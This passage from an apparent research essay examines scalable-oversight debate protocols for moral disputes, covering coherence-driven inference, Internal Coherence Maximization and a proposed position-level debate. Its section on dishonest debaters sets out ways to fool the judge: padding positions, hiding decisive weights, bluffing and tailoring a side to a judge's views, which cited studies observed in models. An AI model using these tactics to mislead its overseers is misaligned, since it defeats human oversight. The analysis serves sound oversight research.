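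Bricman and colleagues illustrate their use of ASPIC+ with a debate about whether to legalise euthanasia, so their method at least extends to ethical questions. They tested whether it picked the same winner as three people did, not whether it picked the right answer.

### Letting a language model draw the web

Thagard and Verbeurgt's sum of constraints includes support as well as conflict, but someone has to specify which claims fit together. For decades, researchers nearly always did this by hand. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could do it instead. In their method, which they call coherence-driven inference, a language model rates the pairs of claims, and a conventional algorithm then finds the most coherent way to divide the claims.

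To test the first stage, they needed sets of claims whose relations they already knew. They generated random networks of 5 to 23 points and wrote a sentence for each point, so that the relations between the sentences matched those in the network. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold" and is unrelated to "the kitchen is bright". The models then tried to reconstruct the network from the sentences alone.

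On sparse networks, where about a fifth of the pairs were related, the best models scored around 0.9, with 1 meaning a perfect reconstruction. On dense networks, where nearly three-quarters of the pairs were related, OpenAI's o1-mini scored between 0.63 and 0.69, and no other model did much better than 0.6. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored around 0.4 on both kinds of network. Expressing the claims with numerical uncertainty made little difference.

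The sparse scores may be less impressive than they look, because if unrelated pairs count as much as the others, a model that called every pair unrelated would score about 0.8. The dense scores probably matter more for philosophy, since claims on a single topic tend to have many connections. All the models tested are old, and newer ones may do much better. But the test had an answer key, and there is none for how well M explains T.

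In an appendix, Huntsman and Thomas extend the method to relations among three or more claims, such as the conflict among Maria's beliefs about the bakery. Their benchmark covered only pairs of claims, so it doesn't show whether language models can detect such conflicts.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* applies the approach to real and literary disputes. In one of these, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had to judge in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was an attacking fighter or an airliner. Thagard had rated the relevant pairs of claims by hand, and the paper compares his ratings with GPT-4's. It prefers GPT-4's ratings in all four of the largest disagreements. In two of them, however, Thagard had recognised that the claims were consistent but marked them as inconsistent for technical reasons, so only the other two are real differences of judgement.

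The example closest to philosophy is the Melian Dialogue, in which Thucydides has the Athenians demand that the small island of Melos submit to them. The Athenians appeal to power and the Melians to justice. A language model summarised the dialogue in 12 claims, and o1-mini then rated the pairs of claims 30 times. The solver used the median ratings to divide the claims into two groups, and its best division mostly separated the two sides. The exceptions were the Athenians' warning that hope is unreliable, which it grouped with the Melian claims, and the Melians' warning that aggression would create new enemies for Athens, which it grouped with the Athenian claims.

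The paper treats these exceptions as significant because Athens conquered a hopeful Melos and later lost the war to Sparta. But they may be accidents of the summary, since the paper also reports a longer version, with 20 claims, in which the corresponding warnings both return to the side that made them. The longer version also has several equally good divisions, which differ on whether the claim that fairness and justice are crucial in conflict belongs with the Melians or the Athenians. The two sides were arguing about that very claim, so a method that can't place it fails to capture their dispute.

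As in Anna's case, a clear division does not determine which half to accept. The paper's solution is to give priority to established facts. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 U.S. case about segregated schools, a psychological experiment with dolls had provided evidence that segregation harmed Black children. The solver grouped the claims about this harm with the case against segregation, so treating those claims as established selects that half. The Melian Dialogue contains no such fact, so a person has to choose.

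According to the paper, the result for *Brown* mirrors the court's reasoning. But the case was almost certainly in o1-mini's training data, so the ratings may have been influenced by the known outcome. To prevent this, the instructions tell the model to ignore whether the claims are true and rate only how consistent they are, but they also say that a true claim and a false one should get the lowest rating. Under that rule, a model that judged S true and M false would have to rate them completely inconsistent, even though M explains S. The ratings would then partly reflect the model's judgments of truth, which the solver would count as coherence.

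### Labels that predict each other

The most successful system of this kind is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), although it was not designed for arguments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces it as a way to train language models on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. ICM takes a set of unlabelled examples, which can be claims to label "true" or "false", and looks for the labels that fit together best according to the model itself. The model then trains on those labels.

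ICM scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α controls how much weight P(D) gets. P(D) measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the model looks at each example along with the labels of all the others, and estimates the probability of the label that the example has. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when someone who knew all the labels but one could confidently guess the last.

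Tom's broken promise shows how this works with two claims. On the earlier figures, the principle has a probability of 0.75 if the judgement about Tom is true, and the judgement has a probability of 0.82 if the principle is true. Adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, which is easier to follow:

| Principle | Judgement | Mutual predictability, as a product |
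|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.61 |
| True | False | 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.05 |
| False | True | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.08 |
| False | False | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 |

ICM would accept both claims, which is also the most probable combination, but by too small a margin. Both claims are 1.5 times as likely to be true as false, yet the score for accepting both is only about 1.2 times the score for rejecting both. This happens because ICM scores each claim only given the other, and so loses some of the separate evidence for each. If two claims were always true or false together, accepting both and rejecting both would get the same perfect score, however strong the evidence that they were true.

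Mutual predictability also has a trivial solution, which is to give everything the same label. The method penalises contradictions to prevent this. Wen and colleagues used very simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, or that if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A. Without such a rule, the method almost always collapsed in one task, but the rule made only a moderate difference in another.

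Finding the best labels for thousands of examples is too hard to do exactly, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving about eight examples random labels, then repeatedly labels or relabels one example and repairs any contradictions that result. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores helps it escape positions like Anna's U and S, which no single change could improve.

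The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code. The table gives the percentage of test answers that a Llama model got right after training on labels from different sources:

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
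|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. CCS, an older method that relies on logical consistency alone, reached only 63% on the second task, so most of ICM's success seems to come from mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

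ICM is also less sensitive to its starting point than reflective equilibrium was in Freivogel's simulations. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search gradually corrected them. The simulated people had only their initial commitments and the logical relations between sentences, whereas ICM uses a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, whose predictions pull the labels back towards familiar concepts.

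This is where most of the outside information enters. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model has to decide whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Answering yes to both is consistent and mutually predictable, but so is answering no to both. The model prefers to answer yes because it has already learned what people mean by "harmless". People also supply the task description and the rules about contradictions.

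*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of its behaviours. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description, if descriptions can leave out whatever the model already predicts. Preferring short descriptions is a standard protection against fitting accidental patterns, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of those predictions. It calls the search for coherence unsupervised but the whole training process semi-supervised.

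The paper also relates debate to this kind of optimisation. If so, training by debate may push an AI system towards coherence across its answers even when each debate ends at a single leaf. That would make the training process more coherentist than the argument in any one debate.

ICM fails when the right concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a hypothetical person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked for the better poem in each pair without explaining this preference, ICM did no better than guessing. Coherence among the labels could not reveal the preference, because the model applied a different standard for what makes a poem good.

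It could also settle on a salient concept other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods like CCS often miss what a model knows, because many prominent features besides truth satisfy the same consistency rules. Wen and colleagues hoped mutual predictability would solve this problem. But if half the statements in a set were in formal English, labelling the formal ones "true" would make the labels easy to predict from each other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests a range of methods on data with traps of this kind, including maths problems with conspicuous but irrelevant features added. It warns that success on ordinary datasets doesn't show how well the methods would do on real tasks beyond human abilities.

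None of Wen and colleagues' main tests involved a philosophical dispute. The nearest was the comparison of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the right answer was the one most of four people preferred. High accuracy there means the model can predict people's values. On Anna's question, ICM would probably favour the judgements and principles that most often appear together in human writing. If few people had ever defended the correct view about killing and saving, it might be as hard for ICM to find as the preference for poems about the sun.

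## What would a debate protocol that respects mutual support look like?

Such a protocol would let two debaters argue over whole positions while the judge answers small questions about how the claims in them fit together. The trouble that recursive debate has with mutual support suggests five requirements:

- The judge must not count a claim twice, as she would if she used the principle about promises as fresh support for her judgement of Tom.
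- She has to see linked claims together. When she took the claims about John and the robbery one at a time, she underestimated all three.
- Either a principle or a judgement must be able to give way, whereas the verdict on a leaf in a recursive debate is final.
- Starting judgements need some weight of their own. Without it, each of Anna's positions tied with its exact opposite.
- The debate has to end. Otherwise Alice and Bob could go back and forth between a principle and a case forever.

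Double counting may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way of combining correlated evidence. Suppose ten experiments suggest that an AI system is safe, but all ten rely on the same doubtful measure. Even if the report on each experiment described its own uncertainty correctly, a reader who treated the ten as independent would be far too confident.

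No published protocol seems to meet all five requirements. The protocol described next combines published parts, and nobody has tested it. Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still lists "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be scored automatically, as future work.

### A debate between positions

The developers first choose a formula for scoring positions. Here it is Thagard and Verbeurgt's sum of satisfied constraints, plus the initial credibility of every claim that the position accepts. The debate then goes as follows:

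1. The judge rates how much each starting judgement should count, before she reads any arguments. Human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did something similar when they recorded a verdict and a confidence level before each debate.
2. Alice and Bob file their positions at the same time. Each accepts or rejects every claim on a shared list. They also propose constraint weights, and the judge settles any that they disagree about.
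3. They take turns. A move adds a case, revises a judgement, revises a principle or challenges a weight. One revision can change several linked claims at once, because Anna could not get from U and S to M, T and S by changing one claim at a time.
4. The judge answers whatever question the move raises, with all the linked claims in view. If the question is about the credibility of T, she considers how much T should count for someone who has no opinion yet about the principles that bear on it.
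5. A program recalculates both scores. The debater who moved gains as many points as her lead has grown, and her opponent loses the same number.
6. The debate ends when both debaters pass in succession. A debater who adopts the other's position concedes, and gains nothing by doing so.

Both debaters must also take a side on each case as soon as it joins the list. A claim comes off the list, along with its constraints, once neither debater still accepts it.

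A debater who adds a case is looking for one in which the other side's principle gives an answer that the judge finds hard to accept. This resembles red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) also includes red teaming among the alignment methods it maps reflective equilibrium onto.

The debate must end because the debaters eventually run out of moves. Each debater may add only a fixed number of new claims. Nobody may challenge the same weight twice unless a new claim linked to it has been added to the list. Each revision must increase the reviser's lead. While the list and the weights stay the same, the debate ends for the same reason as the one-person model by Beisbart and colleagues.

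For any move, Alice's reward is

points for Alice = her lead after the move − her lead before it

and Bob gets the negative of this. If the lead counts as zero before they file their positions, Alice's points for the whole debate add up to her final lead. A series of moves that brings the debaters back to an earlier state earns nothing overall, so arguing in a circle doesn't pay.

### Four moves

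Suppose Alice files the principle about harming someone as a means (M), along with Anna's judgements about the surgeon (T) and the trolley (S). Bob files S and the principle of maximising welfare (U). With the earlier weights, Alice has 14 points and Bob has 13. The new weights below are also invented.

Bob begins by adding a well-known variant of the trolley case. The side track now loops back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits one man and stops. L is the judgement that diverting it is permissible. U supports L, but M conflicts with it, given Anna's further belief that saving five lives does not justify killing one person as a means. The judge gives L a credibility of 2. Bob accepts L and Alice does best to reject it, so Bob leads 20 to 19.

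Alice responds by replacing her principle M with N, the principle that starting a new threat to someone is worse than redirecting an existing one. She also adds a matching belief about when saving five lives is enough. The surgeon starts a new threat, while the person at the switch redirects an existing one, whichever track it is on. N therefore explains T, S and L, and Alice now accepts L as well. Bob disputes how well N explains S and L, and the judge gives each fit a weight of 2. Alice now leads 17 to 16.

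The rule for removing claims affects this result. If M had stayed on the list, Bob would have gained five points relative to Alice, three of them because M explains T and he rejects both. It would be odd to penalise Alice for no longer using a principle that nobody in the debate believes.

Bob then challenges T's credibility with an argument like Singer's, that people recoil from cutting into a living body whatever the reasons for it. The judge partly agrees and lowers T from 2 to 1, so the scores are tied at 16.

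In reply, Alice adds a case that involves no cutting or touching. Someone could open a trapdoor by remote control, so that a man falls in front of the trolley and stops it. D is the judgement that this would be wrong. N supports D with weight 2, and U conflicts with D with weight 3. The judge would have given D a credibility of 2 by itself, but she gives it 1 because she sees it next to T and thinks the two partly express the same reaction. Bob rejects D. Both debaters then pass.

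| Move | Alice | Bob | Alice's lead | Points for the debater who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both file positions | 14 | 13 | 1 | – |
| Bob adds L | 19 | 20 | −1 | 2 |
| Alice replaces M with N and accepts L | 17 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob challenges T | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice adds D | 22 | 21 | 1 | 1 |

Alice wins by a point with a principle she did not hold at the start. The judge answered eight short questions. She rated T, S and U before the debate, L and D when they were added, and T again when Bob challenged it. She also settled two disputes about how well N fits a case.

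Most items in the two final scores cancel out. Alice's lead depends only on the credibility of T, D and U, and on how well N and U each explain S and L. The debaters therefore have reason to argue only about these seven numbers. Neither can gain by disputing how well N explains T, for instance, because Alice gets those points for accepting both claims and Bob gets them for rejecting both.

The judge's work grows with the number of links. If there are twenty claims, each linked to five others, there are 50 links, and she would have at most 70 weights to settle before anyone reopened one. To answer a question about one link, she might have to consider up to ten claims. That is far more work than comparing two version numbers, but she never has to assess the whole position at once.

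### How a dishonest debater would attack it

One way to cheat is to pad a position with claims that support each other. In ArgRank, the scoring program built by Bricman and colleagues, a debater could gain by repeating herself in different words. In this protocol, whether padding helps depends on what the extra claims are linked to. Suppose Alice had opened with both M and M′, which says that using a person is worse than harming him incidentally. The links from M′ to M and T would not have changed her lead, because Bob would satisfy them by rejecting all three claims. But both debaters accept S, and M′ explains S as well as M does, so her lead would have grown by 2.

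Bob's best defence is to challenge M′ as a duplicate of M. The judge then considers whether someone who had given up M would still have any reason to believe M′. If not, the two count as one claim. The model by Beisbart and colleagues avoids the problem by fixing the list of sentences in advance, but that would also have kept L and D out of the debate. A compromise is to have someone other than the debaters write a large pool of cases beforehand, from which the debaters choose.

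Disguised duplicates, such as judgements about different cases that Alice learned from philosophers who already accepted M, are harder to catch. The judge can give a group of similar cases a single shared credibility, as she partly did with T and D. But she has to notice the similarity, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems trained for human approval to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

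Alice could also choose cases to suit her principle. She could find many stories in which someone harms a person as a means and most readers object. If each one added to the principle's credibility, she could win without addressing a case like L. Limiting both debaters to the same number of new cases would reduce this problem, and the judge can rate a case before she learns which principle it favours. Bob can also take one of Alice's cases and change a single detail. If the judge's opinion changes when the surgeon presses a button instead of using a knife, M does not fully explain that opinion.

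A debater may instead choose a position to please the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let language models choose which side to defend on moral and other subjective questions. When given a description of a judge likely to disagree with their own view, the models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. The protocol should therefore hide the judge's ratings until both debaters have stated their positions. This helps only at the start, since later moves reveal what she thinks.

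Hiding a decisive weight in a long list is easier to prevent, because the score is a sum. A program can list every item that would erase or reverse the lead if its weight were zero. Alice and Bob's debate ends with four such items: the fit between N and S, the fit between N and L, the credibility of T, and the credibility of D. Bob can ask the judge to check those again. Alice would do better to inflate many weights slightly. If she overstated fifty weights by a tenth of a point each, she could gain five points without any one weight looking suspicious. Bob's best reply is to have the judge rate a random sample again. If nearly all the new ratings are lower, the other weights are probably inflated too.

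Finally, a debater could bluff. A bad argument that fools the judge for one turn gains points and then loses them when the opponent answers it, so the debater loses nothing overall and gains if the debate ends before the answer. Demski therefore made the penalty for a defeated argument larger than the reward. But the game is then no longer zero-sum, and *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also reports an argument by Vojtech Kovarik against such games. Suppose Bob sees a flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise his chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of only confusing the judge. He will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it makes both debaters lose.

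The position-level protocol keeps the zero-sum reward and deals with bluffing by always giving the other side a chance to reply before the debate ends. It could also transfer a small amount of reward from a debater to her opponent when the judge rejects her challenge, which would keep the game zero-sum. Neither rule helps if Bob can't explain to the judge what is wrong with the bluff.

### Recursive debate with clusters at the leaves

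A less demanding design keeps the tree but makes each leaf a small cluster of linked claims. Alice claims that her position is better than Bob's over a long list of claims. She divides the list into clusters and says on which ones her position is better. Bob picks a cluster, and the judge compares the two positions on just those claims. U, M, T and S could form one cluster, and the judge would see all the links between them.

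*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available rules for the tree. Alice splits her claim and states which sub-claims are true. Bob then either picks a sub-claim for the next round or objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If his objection is right, she loses. The paper's example, like the earlier drug example, is a claim that depends on a majority of published papers. If Alice relies on two-thirds of the papers and the claim is false, a randomly chosen paper from that set has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her. If she relies on only 50 of 99 papers, a single error would overturn the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

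Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare one. They show that this measure is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. If every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round, and so at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of exposing a false answer after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, that is 1 in 16, so repeating the debate 47 times would expose a false answer with at least 95% probability. By comparison, checking the whole tree would take 9,801 judgments if each claim had 99 sub-claims.

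The same reasoning applies to clusters. Suppose the position that wins most clusters is the better one, and Alice says she wins four out of five. If she is wrong overall, at least two of those four claims are false, so Bob has at least a 1/2 chance of picking a false one. This holds even if the false claims are all false for the same reason, which matters when claims support each other. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does, whereas in the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's.

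However, the guarantee assumes that the rule for combining sub-claims is right, and a debater can exploit a flawed rule by padding her evidence. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim, and she lists each of those 50 twice, once as a preprint and once as a journal article. Now 100 of the 149 listed papers support her, or about two-thirds, so Bob can no longer object that her argument is too sensitive. He can't catch her in a false sub-claim either, because every paper she relies on is sound. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater loses at once if her split breaks the agreed rule, so the defence is for the rule to forbid duplicates. For clusters, the rule would have to forbid Alice from using the same judgement in two clusters as if it were new evidence each time, and somebody would have to recognise the repetition.

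Cutting the list into clusters also loses links. If Alice divides twenty claims into five clusters of four, each cluster can contain at most six links, for a total of 30. At least 20 of the 50 links must then run between clusters, where no judge will consider them. Alice can also choose boundaries that favor her case, such as by putting M and T together and leaving the debunking of T in another cluster. The protocol should therefore let Bob bring a few outside claims into any cluster he disputes. This still leaves open whether the judge would have reached the same verdict after considering the links that both debaters left out.

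Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats the judge as a black box that answers separate questions. They assume that the questions at the leaves are all different, since one check would be enough if they were all the same. Mutual support lies between these extremes, because a judge's answer to one question is some evidence of how she will answer a similar one. A protocol that used such connections might need fewer questions, but nobody seems to have designed one.

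### A single comparison of two finished positions

The cheapest design has no moves. Alice and Bob each write out a whole position, and the judge decides which is better. She can take every link into account, and she answers only one question, but it's a very large one. For the dispute with twenty claims, the three designs compare like this:

| Design | Questions for the judge | Claims in view at once | Links nobody considers |
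|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between positions | Up to 70 before any are reopened | Up to 10 | None of those on the list |
| Recursive debate with clusters | 1 per debate, or 5 to check every cluster | 4 | At least 20 of 50 |
| Single comparison | 1 | 20 | None, if she can keep track of them |

The judge may pick the position that she already favoured. Carro and colleagues had four language models debate 145 moral and subjective questions, with a weaker model as the judge. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. They concluded that its prior beliefs probably influenced its verdicts a lot. They had no right answers to compare the verdicts with, so the consistency could also mean that one side usually had the better case. These models are old and the judge was not a person, but human judges have prior beliefs about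 ethics too.

A well-written position may also impress a judge for the wrong reasons. Each model won more often when it defended what it already believed. But when another model compared single arguments, it rated arguments against the writer's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So when a judge compares two polished documents, the quality of the writing is a poor guide to which one its author believes.

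All three kinds of cheating are easier here. Alice can pad her position and choose only convenient cases, and nobody will point this out. She can also mention the decisive assumption just once, in the middle of a long document. The simplest defence is to give each debater one reply and let each choose some of the cases the other must discuss. The debaters should reply at the same time, because the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment favoured whoever spoke second in all but one pairing of models.

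Some evidence suggests that a critic helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares a judge who hears an answer defended with one who also hears it criticised, on programming and logic problems. The criticism raised a measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference for the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can measure whether the critic is better for programming, but not for the surgeon, because they have no answer key.

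Even after a good reply, we can't tell from the judge's verdict what it depended on. If she prefers M, T and S, she may find T compelling, dislike U, or have been impressed by an argument about slavery. Each of these is still open to dispute, and a second judge who disagrees with her won't know what they disagree about. The low cost might justify this when training an AI system on many disputes, but the protocol would be poorly suited to settling one important dispute.

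### One winner or a map of positions

Alice won the four-move debate by one point out of more than twenty. If we keep the weights for how well the principles explain the cases, her final lead is

lead = credibility of T + credibility of D − credibility of U

which was 1 + 1 − 1. A judge who gave T and D no credibility would have put Bob ahead by a point. Declaring Alice the winner hides how little separates them. It would be more informative to say that two positions survive, that both accept S and L, and that Alice's is better only if T and D together deserve more credibility than U.

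A map like this lists every position that comes first for some reasonable choice of weights, and the judgements that decide between them. Drawing it doesn't require trying every combination of weights. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several settings of their three weights lead to the same best views, every setting in between does too. Alice's lead has a similar property because it is a sum. If she is ahead when every disputed weight takes the value least favourable to her that the judge considers reasonable, she is ahead for every other reasonable value. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, have run the model with a broad range of weights and starting points, though not as a debate.

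The case for a map is stronger when people start from different judgements. The community that Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled had trouble converging, and *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* allows that there may be as many equilibria as people. The choice of a single winner would then depend heavily on the judge. If several judges rate T differently, the map can show which position each should prefer, whereas a majority vote would hide the minority's reasons.

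Recent proposals differ on whether debaters should try to agree. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* has language models discuss moral dilemmas until they reach a consensus or complete four rounds. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and replace debate with a shared search for the truth. Two AI systems start with different answers. In each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

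That method relies on the AI systems mostly following instructions and reasoning reliably, so it offers little protection against a dishonest one. Jiang and colleagues also describe an "agreement trap", in which both systems settle on the wrong answer and the judge accepts it. Researchers can count how often this happens on exam questions but not on Anna's question, where two systems trained on the same books might agree too easily. Their idea of a crux is still useful for a map, since T and D are the cruxes between Alice and Bob.

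*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* describes CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot that argues with a person from an opposing set of values. The chatbot aims to help people clarify their values rather than to win, and it tries to identify whether a disagreement is about facts or about which moral commitments should come first. A map could mark the same difference. Further research could help answer the factual question of whether people's reaction to the surgeon comes from a general horror of cutting into bodies. But it might not bring the two sides closer on how much such an origin should count against T, which is partly a question about values.

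Training still needs a numerical reward, but the debaters shouldn't share one for producing a good map, because Kovarik's objection would apply. Each might ignore the other's mistakes if exposing them could spoil the map. It is probably better to base their rewards on the size of the final lead and give the map to the people who will use the result. A narrow win then earns very little, so the systems learn little from disputes that the judge's ratings barely settle.

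People who use a map may not need to choose between the positions on it. Both surviving positions permit diverting the trolley, even on the looping track, so someone facing that decision could act without settling whether U or N is right. They would have to settle that question in the surgeon's case, because the two positions disagree about it.
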